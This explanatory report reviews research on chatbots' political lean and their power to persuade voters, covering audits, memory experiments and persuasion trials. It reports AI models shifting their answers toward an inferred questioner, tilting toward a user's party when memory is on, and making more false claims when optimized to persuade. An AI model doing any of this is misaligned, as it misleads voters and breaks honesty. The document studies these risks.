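An average effect can hide opposite effects on different groups. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* describes reporting one average for everyone as a common failing of research on digital campaigns. In North Carolina, Kalla and Broockman found that a flyer attacking the Republican governor appeared to win over black voters and put off white ones, but they found no general pattern of this kind across their studies.

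Calling an effect "zero" also reflects what matters to a campaign manager. The upper end of Kalla and Broockman's interval, 0.55 points, would be 550,000 votes if it applied to all of 100 million voters. The effect of Fox on the average voter in a town that had it, between 0.26 and 0.7 points, lies mostly inside the same interval, so the two bodies of research conflict less than their headline findings suggest. The effect per person exposed does look far larger for Fox, most likely because the experiments tested one extra contact while Fox viewers kept watching. Kalla and Broockman say that many effects too small for a field experiment to detect could together matter in some elections.

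### Search rankings and undecided voters

*The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact on the outcomes of elections* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015) is the nearest precedent for the worry about chatbots. Search engines, like chatbots, answer people's questions, while advertisements and news channels reach people unasked. Most people also take search rankings to be neutral.

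Researchers built a mock search engine and asked undecided voters to research the candidates in a real election with it. All participants could reach the same web pages, but one group saw pages favouring one candidate at the top, another saw pages favouring the other candidate, and a comparison group saw a mixture. Across five experiments with 4,556 people in the United States and India, biased rankings raised the number who would vote for the favoured candidate by 20% or more in most cases. Few participants noticed the bias, and even fewer did when the researchers placed a page favouring the other candidate near the top.

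The 20% is a relative increase. If 50 people in 100 preferred a candidate before searching and 60 did afterwards, Epstein and Robertson count a 20% gain, while a pollster would report a gain of ten points. Ten points is still a huge effect beside the 0.13 that Kalla and Broockman found, but the design of the experiments explains much of the gap. The American participants read about a 2010 Australian election whose candidates most of them didn't know, so nearly everything they learned came from the rankings. They stated a preference minutes later and never had to vote. When the researchers ran the experiment in India during the 2014 election, voters had been hearing about the candidates for months, and the relative gain fell to roughly 10%.

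Epstein and Robertson estimated how much their laboratory effect could change an election by applying it to undecided voters who are online. If 80% of voters are online and 10% of those are undecided, this group makes up 8% of the electorate. An even split would give each of two candidates 4%. A 25% relative gain for one candidate would then move 1% of the electorate from the other, which changes the margin by two points, more than the winning margin in many elections.

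The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that every undecided voter would shift as much as participants did in a single laboratory session, stay shifted until election day and hear nothing from anyone else in the meantime. The campaign experiments suggest that the effects of early persuasion fade and that persuasion close to an election has almost no effect. The calculation also assumes a search engine that biases its results as heavily as the experimenters did, which is much more than a slight lean. Epstein later estimated, from search results collected from 95 people, that biased Google results had shifted at least 2.6 million votes to Hillary Clinton in 2016. Critics objected that he had extrapolated from a very small panel and had not measured anyone's vote. The experiments remain good evidence that the order of information can sway people who know little and have no reason to be suspicious,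 but they are poor evidence for any particular number of votes.

### News channel or advertisement?

Whether the Fox result or the campaign result is the better guide to chatbots depends on how people use them. Someone who consults the same assistant every day, and has come to trust it on recipes and spreadsheets, resembles a news channel's viewer more than a voter who gets a flyer. Any lean would reach that person repeatedly, from a source that doesn't present itself as partisan. In these respects, the finding that Fox's effect had not faded by 2004 is more relevant than the rapid decay after a single canvasser's visit.

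Fox talks about politics for much of the day, and by Martin and Yurukoglu's figures people watched it for an average of about 60 minutes a week. A chatbot brings up politics only when somebody asks. A person who asks it one political question a week might spend two or three minutes reading the answer, about as long as the extra viewing that a better channel number produced. That extra viewing shifted the vote by 0.3 points, but Fox's slant, in their model, was close to that of the median Republican in Congress. If a chatbot leaned a tenth as far and the effect shrank in proportion, both of which are guesses, the shift would be 0.03 points among those who asked.

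People who get voting advice from a chatbot are also a self-selected group, because they have to ask for it. Committed partisans have little reason to ask whom to vote for, so those who do are more likely to be undecided, as Epstein and Robertson's participants were. They may ask most about the contests they know least about. If those include ballot measures and primaries, where Kalla and Broockman found that campaigns can persuade voters, such contests would be a better place to look first for an effect than a presidential election.

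Talking with voters does not guarantee influencing them. When Kalla and Broockman pooled every study of personal contact near a general election, including their own, they estimated an effect of 0.58 points, with an interval from −0.50 to 1.66, even though canvassers had asked voters at their doors what they cared about. Separate experiments are needed to find out whether chatbots do better than canvassers. Whether chatbots would push everyone the same way depends on how far the deployed ones lean.

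## How far deployed chatbots lean, and whether they lean together

Researchers infer a chatbot's political lean from its answers, so the result depends on what they ask and who judges whether an answer is slanted. The same model can rank among the most conservative on one test and among the most liberal on another. But nearly every test finds that most chatbots lean left.

### Political questionnaires

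The easiest way to measure a chatbot's lean is to give it a political quiz written for people. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) used three sets of questions, including the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz that asks how strongly users agree with 62 statements. All six leading models it tested leaned left on all three sets.

In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025, revised in 2026 to cover newer models), Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues compared chatbots with real voters. They told 41 models to pretend to be a US voter and answer 46 policy questions from a survey of 60,000 Americans, using a single word for each, such as "support" or "oppose". Every model came out on the Democratic side. Even the most conservative ones gave more liberal answers than the average woman in the survey. On individual issues, about half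 of the models' positions were to the left of the average strong Democrat, and only about 3% to the right of the average strong Republican. The lean was strongest on healthcare, government spending, climate and welfare. On guns, immigration and taxes, most models fell between the two parties' strong supporters.

These results probably make the lean look larger than it is in ordinary use. A one-word answer leaves no room for balance, so a slight preference looks the same as a strong one. When Aldahoul and colleagues asked the models to answer as an AI instead of as a voter, several refused to take sides. The models also looked fairly moderate on the main partisan divide when asked to vote on 1,221 real bills as members of Congress. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative models on the bills but among the most liberal on the voter survey. The subtitle of *Progressive in Principle, Centrist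 in Practice* (2026) describes political bias in these models as "instrument-dependent".

Scores also depend on who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* found that models' answers shifted strongly when the models were told the asker was a conservative Republican. A questionnaire score may therefore combine a model's own lean with an adjustment to whoever appears to be giving the test.

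Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes giving political quizzes to seven chatbots. The researchers asked each question three times and nudged a reluctant chatbot up to five times. Google's Gemini refused throughout, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, refused often. Either could still lean politically in ordinary use, because someone who asks whether rent control works will usually get an answer. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had moved to the right on the Political Compass since an earlier researcher's test, but a Pew Research Center quiz still classed it as an "establishment liberal".

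The lean also appears outside American politics. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* reports that Stephanie Brandl and her colleagues tested several leading models in February and March 2026 on statements from Danish election quizzes. All of the models came out at or left of the centre.

Brandl's team also asked chatbots to recommend parties to invented voters with views copied from real candidates. The chatbots recommended three parties disproportionately often: the Red–Green Alliance on the far left, the Moderates in the centre and the Liberal Alliance on the right. Some chatbots never gave the Conservatives or Venstre, two established centre-right parties, as a first choice. So in a country with many parties, a chatbot's position on the issues may poorly predict which parties it helps.

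### Asking people to rate the answers

In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, of Dartmouth and Stanford, put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and showed pairs of the anonymised answers to 10,007 Americans. Both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) summarises the respondents' 180,126 judgments, in which nearly all the models came across as favouring Democratic views.

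*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that people thought nearly all the models leaned left on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a stronger lean than Democrats did, and saw it in the models of all eight companies, while Democrats saw one in the models of seven. This agreement matters because people often think neutral coverage favours the other side, so if only Republicans had seen a lean, they might have imagined it.

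Answers about the death penalty show what the raters were reacting to. The answer from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba called for abolition, arguing that execution gives people no second chance, and did not mention victims' families or whether the penalty deters crime. The answer from Google's model, which was told to be neutral, included strong arguments from both sides and noted that American states disagree. Telling a model to be neutral generally made its answers seem less slanted, so developers can easily reduce at least part of the lean.

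The raters saw by far the strongest lean in OpenAI's models, about four times as strong as in Google's. Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. xAI advertises its models as unbiased, but the raters saw the second-strongest lean in them.

Hall acknowledges that people may find a factually wrong answer neutral and a correct one biased. Raters can also miss a lean created by omission, since they won't notice that an argument is missing if they have never heard it.

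### One-sided answers

In June 2026 *The Washington Post* published a simpler test. It asked six chatbots political questions and counted how many answers gave only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning arguments, or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that 80% of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments, and one gave only right-leaning arguments. The left-only share was 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, and 40% for Grok 4.3. It was 7% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose other answers all gave both sides.

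Claude and Grok gave only left-leaning arguments at almost the same rate, according to Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026). Claude's other answers all gave both sides, whereas a third of all Grok's answers gave only right-leaning arguments. Subtracting the share of right-only answers from the share of left-only ones gives a net left lean of 43 points for Claude and about 7 for Grok. In a national total, Grok's one-sided answers would largely offset each other, although anyone who asked only about taxes or only about transgender rights would still get one side.

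The percentages for most of the models are consistent with a test of about 30 questions. With so few, a figure of 43% has a margin of error of about 18 points either way, so a different selection of topics could easily have changed the order of Claude and Grok. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows* also notes that the test looked only at short answers. Longer answers might have included the other side.

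Arya, a chatbot that the conservative social network Gab sells as a Christian and conservative alternative, shows how much the method matters. In the Brookings test, it scored at the far right of Pew's scale. In the *Post*'s test, half of its answers were exclusively left-leaning, and it gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones. Gab may have changed the model between the tests, or its training may have taught the model to pick conservative options in a quiz without changing how it explains an issue in its own words.

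### Replaying real users' questions

Researchers write the questions in all of these tests, and people may ask chatbots quite different ones. Aldahoul and colleagues instead searched a large collection of real ChatGPT conversations and found 1,019 political ones. They sent the user's question from each conversation to five newer models. They then had three other models label the original ChatGPT answer and the five new ones as conservative, liberal or neutral. Each of the three received all six answers together, without names and in shuffled order.

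All three judges gave usable labels for 883 questions, and the majority decided each label. The *net liberal lean* is the percentage of answers labelled liberal minus the percentage labelled conservative.

| Source of the answers | Conservative | Neutral | Liberal | Net liberal lean (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) | 6.5% | 80.8% | 12.8% | 6.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 13.4% | 66.2% | 20.4% | 7.1 |
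| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.1% | 79.4% | 16.6% | 12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8% | 79.6% | 17.6% | 14.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.9% | 76.2% | 20.9% | 18.0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 6.0% | 64.4% | 29.6% | 23.5 |

This is a much milder picture than the questionnaires give. Every model gave mostly neutral answers. When a model did take a side, it was usually the liberal one, by about six to one for Claude and seven to one for Qwen. The table counts slanted answers but doesn't measure how slanted they were, so a net lean of 15 points could come from mild tilts or outright advocacy.

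The lowest figure is weak evidence about ChatGPT today because the original answers came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI has long since replaced. GPT-4 had a net lean of 2.1 points, while the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 had one of 8.6. A newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, gave the most one-sided answers in the *Post*'s test.

The lean also varies by topic. On criminal justice reform, racial equality, economic inequality and the environment, nearly all of the five newer models gave liberal answers on balance. Grok leaned conservative on surveillance and was the only one of the six models to lean conservative on war.

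Grok's overall figure is a little misleading. The conversations included 66 prompts about alternative histories involving the Nazis, and the judges labelled 59% of Grok's answers to them conservative. Those conservative answers make up about a third of Grok's total, but alternative histories have no obvious bearing on how people vote. Without those prompts, Grok's net lean would be between 9 and 13 points.

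The judging is the weakest part of the study. The judges often disagreed about whether an answer was slanted at all. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, averaged 0.38, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Aldahoul and colleagues write that the judges came from laboratories with no model among those generating the new answers, but Anthropic and Mistral each supplied both a judge and one of the five newer models. The remaining judge came from OpenAI, whose models wrote the original answers.

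AI judges may also have their own lean. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found that models asked to classify news articles frequently labelled neutral ones as left-leaning. If the judges here did the same, they would make every model in the table look more liberal than it is. The differences between models' scores are therefore more reliable than each score's distance from zero.

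### The developers' own tests

Anthropic published its own evaluation of political even-handedness in November 2025. The figures below are therefore self-reported, and the company has an interest in a good result. Anthropic gave each model 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The two requests in a pair ask for the same kind of help from opposite political positions, for instance an essay in favour of each party's healthcare policy. A model scores poorly if it gives one side three detailed paragraphs and the other a few bullet points.

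On Anthropic's test of political even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded all the answers, including its own. Its grades agreed with GPT-5's on 92% of the pairs that Anthropic used to compare the graders, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. Anthropic ran Claude with a system prompt that tells it to be even-handed, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can make an appreciable difference, so the comparison between companies is not quite fair.

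A model with a high score could still have the kind of lean that matters at scale. The score measures how often a model treats both sides alike, but not which side it treats worse when it doesn't. A model that shortchanged each side equally often could score badly and have no net lean. Many of the requests also openly ask for one side's case, and a model could write equally good essays for both parties but still favour one when asked a plain question.

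Brookings says Anthropic's and OpenAI's evaluations are both too opaque for outsiders to know what they measure. The criticism fits OpenAI better, since Brookings found no way to reproduce OpenAI's evaluation and little detail on how OpenAI wrote its 500 prompts. Anthropic released its prompts and grading instructions, so other researchers can rerun or change its test.

### Do different companies' models lean together?

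Competition between companies can offset only the part of the lean that their models do not share. In the replayed conversations, the shared part looks large. The six sources have an average net lean of about 14 points, and a typical source is within about six points of that. If users had been split evenly among the six, they would have received that average lean, which is more than double what they got from the original ChatGPT. In this case, competition would have made the national lean larger.

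Models with similar average leans can still differ on particular issues, as Grok does on war. *IssueBench* (2025) compared eight models from four families issue by issue, using about 2.5 million realistic requests for writing help. It found "strikingly similar biases" on the vast majority of issues, which is probably the most direct evidence of a shared lean.

The companies' rankings are much less stable:

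| Company | Left lean seen by raters, 2025 | Left-only answers, *Post* test | Net liberal lean, replayed questions | Even-handedness, Anthropic's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | strongest | 80% | 6.3 points (old models) | 89% |
| xAI | second strongest | 40% | 7.1 points | 96% |
| DeepSeek | near neutral | 70% | 12.5 points | not tested |
| Google | near neutral | 7% | not tested | 97% |

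Google's models do well in every one of these four tests that included them. DeepSeek's ranged from near neutral to 70% one-sided, and xAI's from the second most slanted to nearly the least. Some of this variation must come from new versions, since every column used different models, and some comes from the tests themselves. A user who wants to avoid a lean would have trouble choosing a chatbot on this evidence. But Google's results show that a shared lean is not inevitable, at least when a developer trains a model to present both sides.

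A bias shared by AI judges would look exactly like a lean shared by the models they judge. The human ratings suggest that the lean is not just a product of such bias, because both Democrats and Republicans saw it without any AI judge, but these ratings cannot confirm its size.

Researchers disagree about where the shared lean comes from. Brookings points to the training text, much of which comes from Wikipedia and from Reddit, whose users lean left. Aldahoul and colleagues attribute the lean to the later training that turns a raw text predictor into a chatbot. They gave the voter survey to three families of models before and after that stage. The models were mostly near the political centre before it, and all three families had moved left and sat close to strong Democrats afterwards. Raw models are awkward to survey, though, and the researchers had to drop a fourth family because its untuned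 version always picked whichever answer came first. The sample was also small and included none of today's leading products. Still, if similar methods of training assistants to please people push models in the same direction, rival companies could arrive at the same lean without copying one another.

Search can also produce a shared lean, because chatbots that search the web may find the same pages. Stanford APARC's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* describes an experiment during Japan's lower-house election in February 2026. When the researchers gave five models left-leaning policy positions and asked for voting guidance, the models recommended the Japanese Communist Party. The researchers attribute the results to which sources the models could access. A lean like this could change within days if a newspaper opened or closed its site to chatbots, even if the models stayed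 the same.

### When memory changes the answer

Most of these audits are also limited because they test a model through an API, a connection that lets programmers send it questions directly, without any history of the user. The consumer version of ChatGPT has a memory that draws on a user's earlier conversations. A person who has spent months asking it about church events or union meetings might get a different answer about an election than an audit would.

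Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) tested this just before the US midterm elections of November 2026. Between 31 October and 3 November, it recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. The participants told the researchers about their politics, which the researchers did not pass on to ChatGPT, and then installed a browser extension that sent political questions from their own accounts. The questions included where the Senate candidates stood on an issue, how tariffs had affected the country, what had happened at a local rally, and whom to vote for if the cost of living mattered most.

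The extension sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The repeats showed how much ChatGPT's answers vary even when the memory setting stays the same. Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). They saw the four answers together in random order and were not told which had used memory. Comparing ratings with memory on and off largely removes the effect of a judge's own slant. If a judge rates every answer half a point too far left, the error is the same in both conditions and cancels out when one rating is subtracted from the other.

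Memory changed the slant of the answers. Answers with and without memory differed by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers from the same setting did, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. The difference was largest for local election news, where answers with and without memory differed by at least one point in 38% of comparisons, against 24% for two answers from the same setting.

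With memory on, answers moved toward the user's party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, which is less than a tenth of a point. The shift was inconsistent, with answers moving at least one point closer to the user's party 19% of the time and at least one point further away 14% of the time. Answers to Democrats moved 0.11 standard deviations toward the Democrats, and answers to Republicans moved 0.08 toward the Republicans, though the Republican shift, taken by itself, could be due to chance. The shift was largest for Democrats when they asked for voting advice (0.24) and for Republicans when they asked about local news (0.31).

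The judges found an outright endorsement in only 2 of ChatGPT's 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), the first posting of the same audit, gives two examples of how answers changed with memory on. A Republican in Ohio who cared most about drug prices got an answer rated −1.5 without memory and 0 with it. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 without memory. With memory, the answer was rated −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate.

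Most of the changes were far less obvious. The researchers found no difference in the political lean of the websites ChatGPT cited or in its tone about the candidates, and they suspect that the slant lies in what the answers emphasise. The order in which the answers named the candidates gives some evidence that doesn't depend on an AI judge. With memory on, the share of answers to Democrats that named the Republican candidate first fell from 56% to 48%. The share for Republicans also fell, from 59% to 56%. It would have risen if the chatbot were following its users, but the change is small enough to be chance.

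Princeton CITP calls these results preliminary and says the numbers may change. The effect could also be larger than measured, because ChatGPT can often see a user's name and approximate location even with memory off, so the comparison answers were not completely free of personalization.

A lean that follows the user has a very different effect on a country from one that everybody shares. Suppose a chatbot's answers have a shared lean of $m$, with a lean to the right counted as positive, and also move by $d$ toward each user's party. Democrats get answers with a lean of $m-d$ and Republicans get $m+d$. If the two groups are equally large, the average is

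$$\frac{(m-d)+(m+d)}{2} = m.$$

If we count both parties equally, the part that follows the user cancels out of the average, however large it is, and appears only in the gap between the two parties' answers, which is $2d$. In the Princeton audit, memory moved this average by only about 0.015 standard deviations toward the Democrats, but moved the two parties' answers 0.19 standard deviations apart. If 60% of users were Democrats, the average would move by 0.034, still a small fraction of the gap.

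Memory therefore seems to divide users more than it pushes them all one way. It does not remove the shared lean $m$, which the audit's main figures exclude because they measure only what memory adds. Most people who get answers shifted toward their own party would probably have voted for it anyway. Undecided voters may have left fewer signs of a party in their past conversations. If so, memory shifts their answers less, and the lean in those answers is mostly the shared one.

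## Experiments in which a chatbot was told to persuade

An audit records what a chatbot writes, but to estimate the average effect $e$, researchers have to measure how much a conversation changes people's opinions. Most of them have used steered chatbots. Since 2024, such experiments have involved more than 100,000 people.

### Arguing for a candidate

Before the 2024 US presidential election, Hause Lin and colleagues asked 2,306 Americans how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Each participant then exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for one of the candidates, chosen at random. The chatbot had instructions to be respectful, rely on facts and acknowledge the participant's views. Participants knew it would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the press release for the resulting paper in *Nature*.

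Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in the same journal, that support for the chatbot's candidate rose by about 2–3 points on a 0–100 scale. People who had opposed the candidate moved more. In *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, Bailey and Torres (2025) report a shift of 3.9 points among likely Trump voters who talked with the pro-Harris chatbot for about six minutes. They say this is roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020.

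The factor of four probably overstates the chatbot's advantage, because it uses the result for opponents, who had the most room to move. The 2016 advertisements that Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested moved ratings by 0.05 on a five-point scale, equivalent to about 1.25 points on a 100-point scale. The chatbot's effect across all participants was 2–3 points, about twice as large. David Rand, a senior author of the chatbot study, told Scientific American that it was "not a huge effect".

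Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada, with about 1,500 people, and Poland, with about 2,100. The chatbots moved opponents of their candidate by up to 10 points, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). In Massachusetts, conversations about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs also had double-digit effects. Americans had spent nine years forming a view of Trump and probably much less time on psychedelics. Kalla and Broockman found a similar pattern for campaigns, which were also more persuasive on ballot measures.

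The chatbots were more persuasive when they discussed policy rather than personality, and when they gave specific evidence. Emotional appeals and explicit calls to vote were rarer and less effective. Most of the chatbots' factual claims were accurate, but in all three countries those arguing for right-leaning candidates made more false claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones. Rand warned, in Cornell's account on AIhub, that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission". A slight lean would probably work by omission too, since a missing argument is harder to notice than a factual error.

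### What made some chatbots more persuasive

The largest of these studies, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested persuasion about policies instead of candidates. Between December 2024 and May 2025, the researchers recruited 76,977 UK adults and had 19 models argue for positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the assigned position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Compared with a group that had no persuasive conversation, they moved an average of 9.4 points toward that position, or 15.2 points if they had disagreed at the start.

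Some of that effect does not depend on conversation. In two of the three experiments, other participants read a 200-word persuasive message written by the same model. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points more than its written message did. Hackenburg and colleagues describe this as 41% more persuasive, so the message alone must have moved readers by about seven points. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The UK study had a much larger sample, so it is better evidence that conversation helps, but even there most of the effect seems to come from reading a decent argument on a subject people may not have thought much about.

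Hackenburg and colleagues varied several features of the models to see which ones mattered:

| Change | Added effect (points on the 0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Choosing an open model's replies by predicted persuasiveness | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
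| Choosing a commercial model's replies by predicted persuasiveness | 0.6 |
| Tailoring the conversation to the individual | 0.4 |

The researchers trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to estimate how far each possible reply would shift someone's view. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies and sent the one with the highest estimate. This method increased the shift produced by a small version of Meta's freely available Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A campaign would therefore not need a leading company's best model or its permission to be this persuasive.

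Tailoring messages to each participant did surprisingly little, given how much people have worried about personalized campaigns. Some models received only the participant's initial opinion and reasons, while the researchers trained others on data that also covered age, gender, party and ideology. None of these methods added more than a point. This adds a little to the worry about scale, because it means that one generic case for a policy, sent to everybody, would be almost as persuasive as tailored messages.

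The gap between the two versions of GPT-4o is the most relevant result for chatbots that nobody has told to persuade. The versions were probably similar in size and differed in their later training, the details of which OpenAI has not published. OpenAI may not have been trying to make the model more persuasive. If an ordinary update can raise a model's effect by 3.5 points when it is told to persuade, $e$ can change from one version to the next, and last year's estimate may not apply to this year's product.

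The more persuasive versions tended to make more checkable factual claims. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasion between conditions. This is a correlation across conditions, so it does not prove that adding a claim to a given reply would make it more persuasive.

The chatbots were less accurate when they made more claims. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers, judged 81% of all claims accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue from information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimate that a chatbot with every feature set for maximum persuasion would move people by 15.9 points on average, and people who opposed its position by 26.5,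 while getting nearly 30% of its claims wrong.

The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. In one condition, the researchers told a Llama model to make up information, and it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of trying to say a great deal, so a chatbot could possibly be both accurate and very persuasive.

### Against campaign videos

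These experiments don't show whether chatbots persuade better than existing campaign methods, because comparing effects across separate studies is risky. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested both in the same experiment.

In August 2025, researchers recruited 12,988 people online and assigned each to one of two issues. On immigration, some participants watched a 30–60 second campaign video in favour of letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state tuition at state colleges. Others discussed the policy with a chatbot that argued for it, and a comparison group watched a video unrelated to politics. The chatbots raised the share of people supporting the policy by 20.3 percentage points (confidence interval roughly 18.5–22.1), and the campaign video raised it by 13.5 points (roughly 11–16).

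The chatbots argued against raising the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour and increased the share of people who did not support the raise by 13.6 points. A technical fault replaced the human video with a blank page, so Chen and colleagues used an earlier study to estimate the video's effect. They estimated 5.9 points after adjusting for differences between the two groups of participants. This comparison between the chatbots and the video is weaker than the one on immigration.

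The chatbots also had more time to make their case. A typical conversation had seven turns and 614 words of argument from the model, while the video lasted at most a minute. The experiment does not show which persuades more people per pound or per minute, which a campaign would want to know when deciding where to spend its money.

The short video moved support for a tuition policy by 13.5 points. In similar survey experiments by Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, advertisements shifted voting intentions for president by only about 0.7 points. A chatbot's large effect on the tuition question is therefore weak evidence of how it would do in a presidential race.

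Chen and colleagues found no overall benefit from telling chatbots to argue from information. The instruction cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7, while the other three models did slightly better with it. The advice to pack a conversation with facts may therefore hold for some models but not for others. In a second experiment, run in November 2025 with newer models and 6,157 people, each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view. Across the two experiments, Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

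In the first experiment, no chatbot refused to argue the side it was given. If chatbots argued for one party but refused to argue for the other, their developers would be giving the first party an advantage even if both had equal access, and the effects of steering chatbots toward each side would be less likely to cancel out.

### Against champion debaters

Human persuaders are a tougher comparison than a video because they can reply. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had leading models and several groups of people argue for the same ten UK policy positions in text conversations. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic. All participants rated the policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

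The models moved people by about 13 points, compared with 8.3 for elite debaters, including four world champions, 6.9 for professional canvassers and 4.7 for ordinary online workers. The debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. In the two experiments with debaters and lay persuaders, none of the 275 persuaders had an estimated effect above the models' average.

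The debaters then got coaching. They could practise against the AI, see which of their own conversations had worked, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, but the gain was small enough that it could have been due to chance, and the models stayed about four points ahead.

The models lost their advantage over coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues limited them to human speed and length. The estimated difference in persuasion was zero, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way. Without the limits, the models wrote 294-word replies in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The limits also reduced the models' checkable claims from 37 per conversation to about 12. The advantage therefore seems to come from volume, not special insight into what people want to hear. Participants were poor at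 spotting errors, and false claims were associated with about as much persuasion as true ones.

Chatbots normally give long, fast answers, so the limited version is the artificial one. The debaters also faced artificial limits. They could not paste in prepared text, and they talked only to strangers, who might be more easily persuaded by a friend or a local doctor.

### From opinions to signatures

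Opinions matter politically when people act on them, and rating an opinion in a survey takes little effort. For *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) therefore asked people to sign real petitions. They recruited 14,779 UK adults for two experiments and assigned each to one of eight petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as having signed only if they opened a separate website, entered a name and email address and agreed to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

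In the first experiment, people who had talked with a persuasive chatbot were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had talked with an AI about a neutral topic. In the second, the difference was 19.7 points. The conversations lasted seven minutes on average.

The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. With so few combinations and strategies, these figures are very imprecise. The first is compatible with anything from about −0.5 to 0.5. Hackenburg and colleagues rightly report "no evidence of a correlation", which is a weaker claim than saying there is evidence that the two effects are unrelated.

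There is firmer evidence that learning about an issue is linked more closely to changes in opinion than to signing. In the first experiment, participants' sense of how much they had learned correlated at 0.87 with the change in their opinions but did not correlate with signing. In the second, arguing from information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing minds and the worst for getting signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a chatbot free to mix all the strategies.

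Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. Campaigners call the first effect persuasion and the second mobilisation. An experiment that measures only opinions would not detect a chatbot that helped one side by nudging its sympathisers to act. But it is harder to get people to vote weeks later than to sign a petition, which takes a minute and can be done while the conversation is fresh.

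The result was similar when the goal was to raise money. In the last experiment of the study with expert persuaders, Claude Opus 4.6 and professional fundraisers each asked people to donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The average donation was about 21 pence higher than in the comparison group when Claude asked, and about 7 pence higher when the fundraisers did.

### How much is left later

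The effects of these conversations have outlasted those of Rick Perry's television advertisements. About a third of the effect in the US presidential experiment remained after a month, according to Vargiu and Nai. In the UK study of 707 issues, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to people who had talked with GPT-4o and found 36% to 42% of the effect still there a month later. (News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* gives "about half" for Britain, which is generous.)

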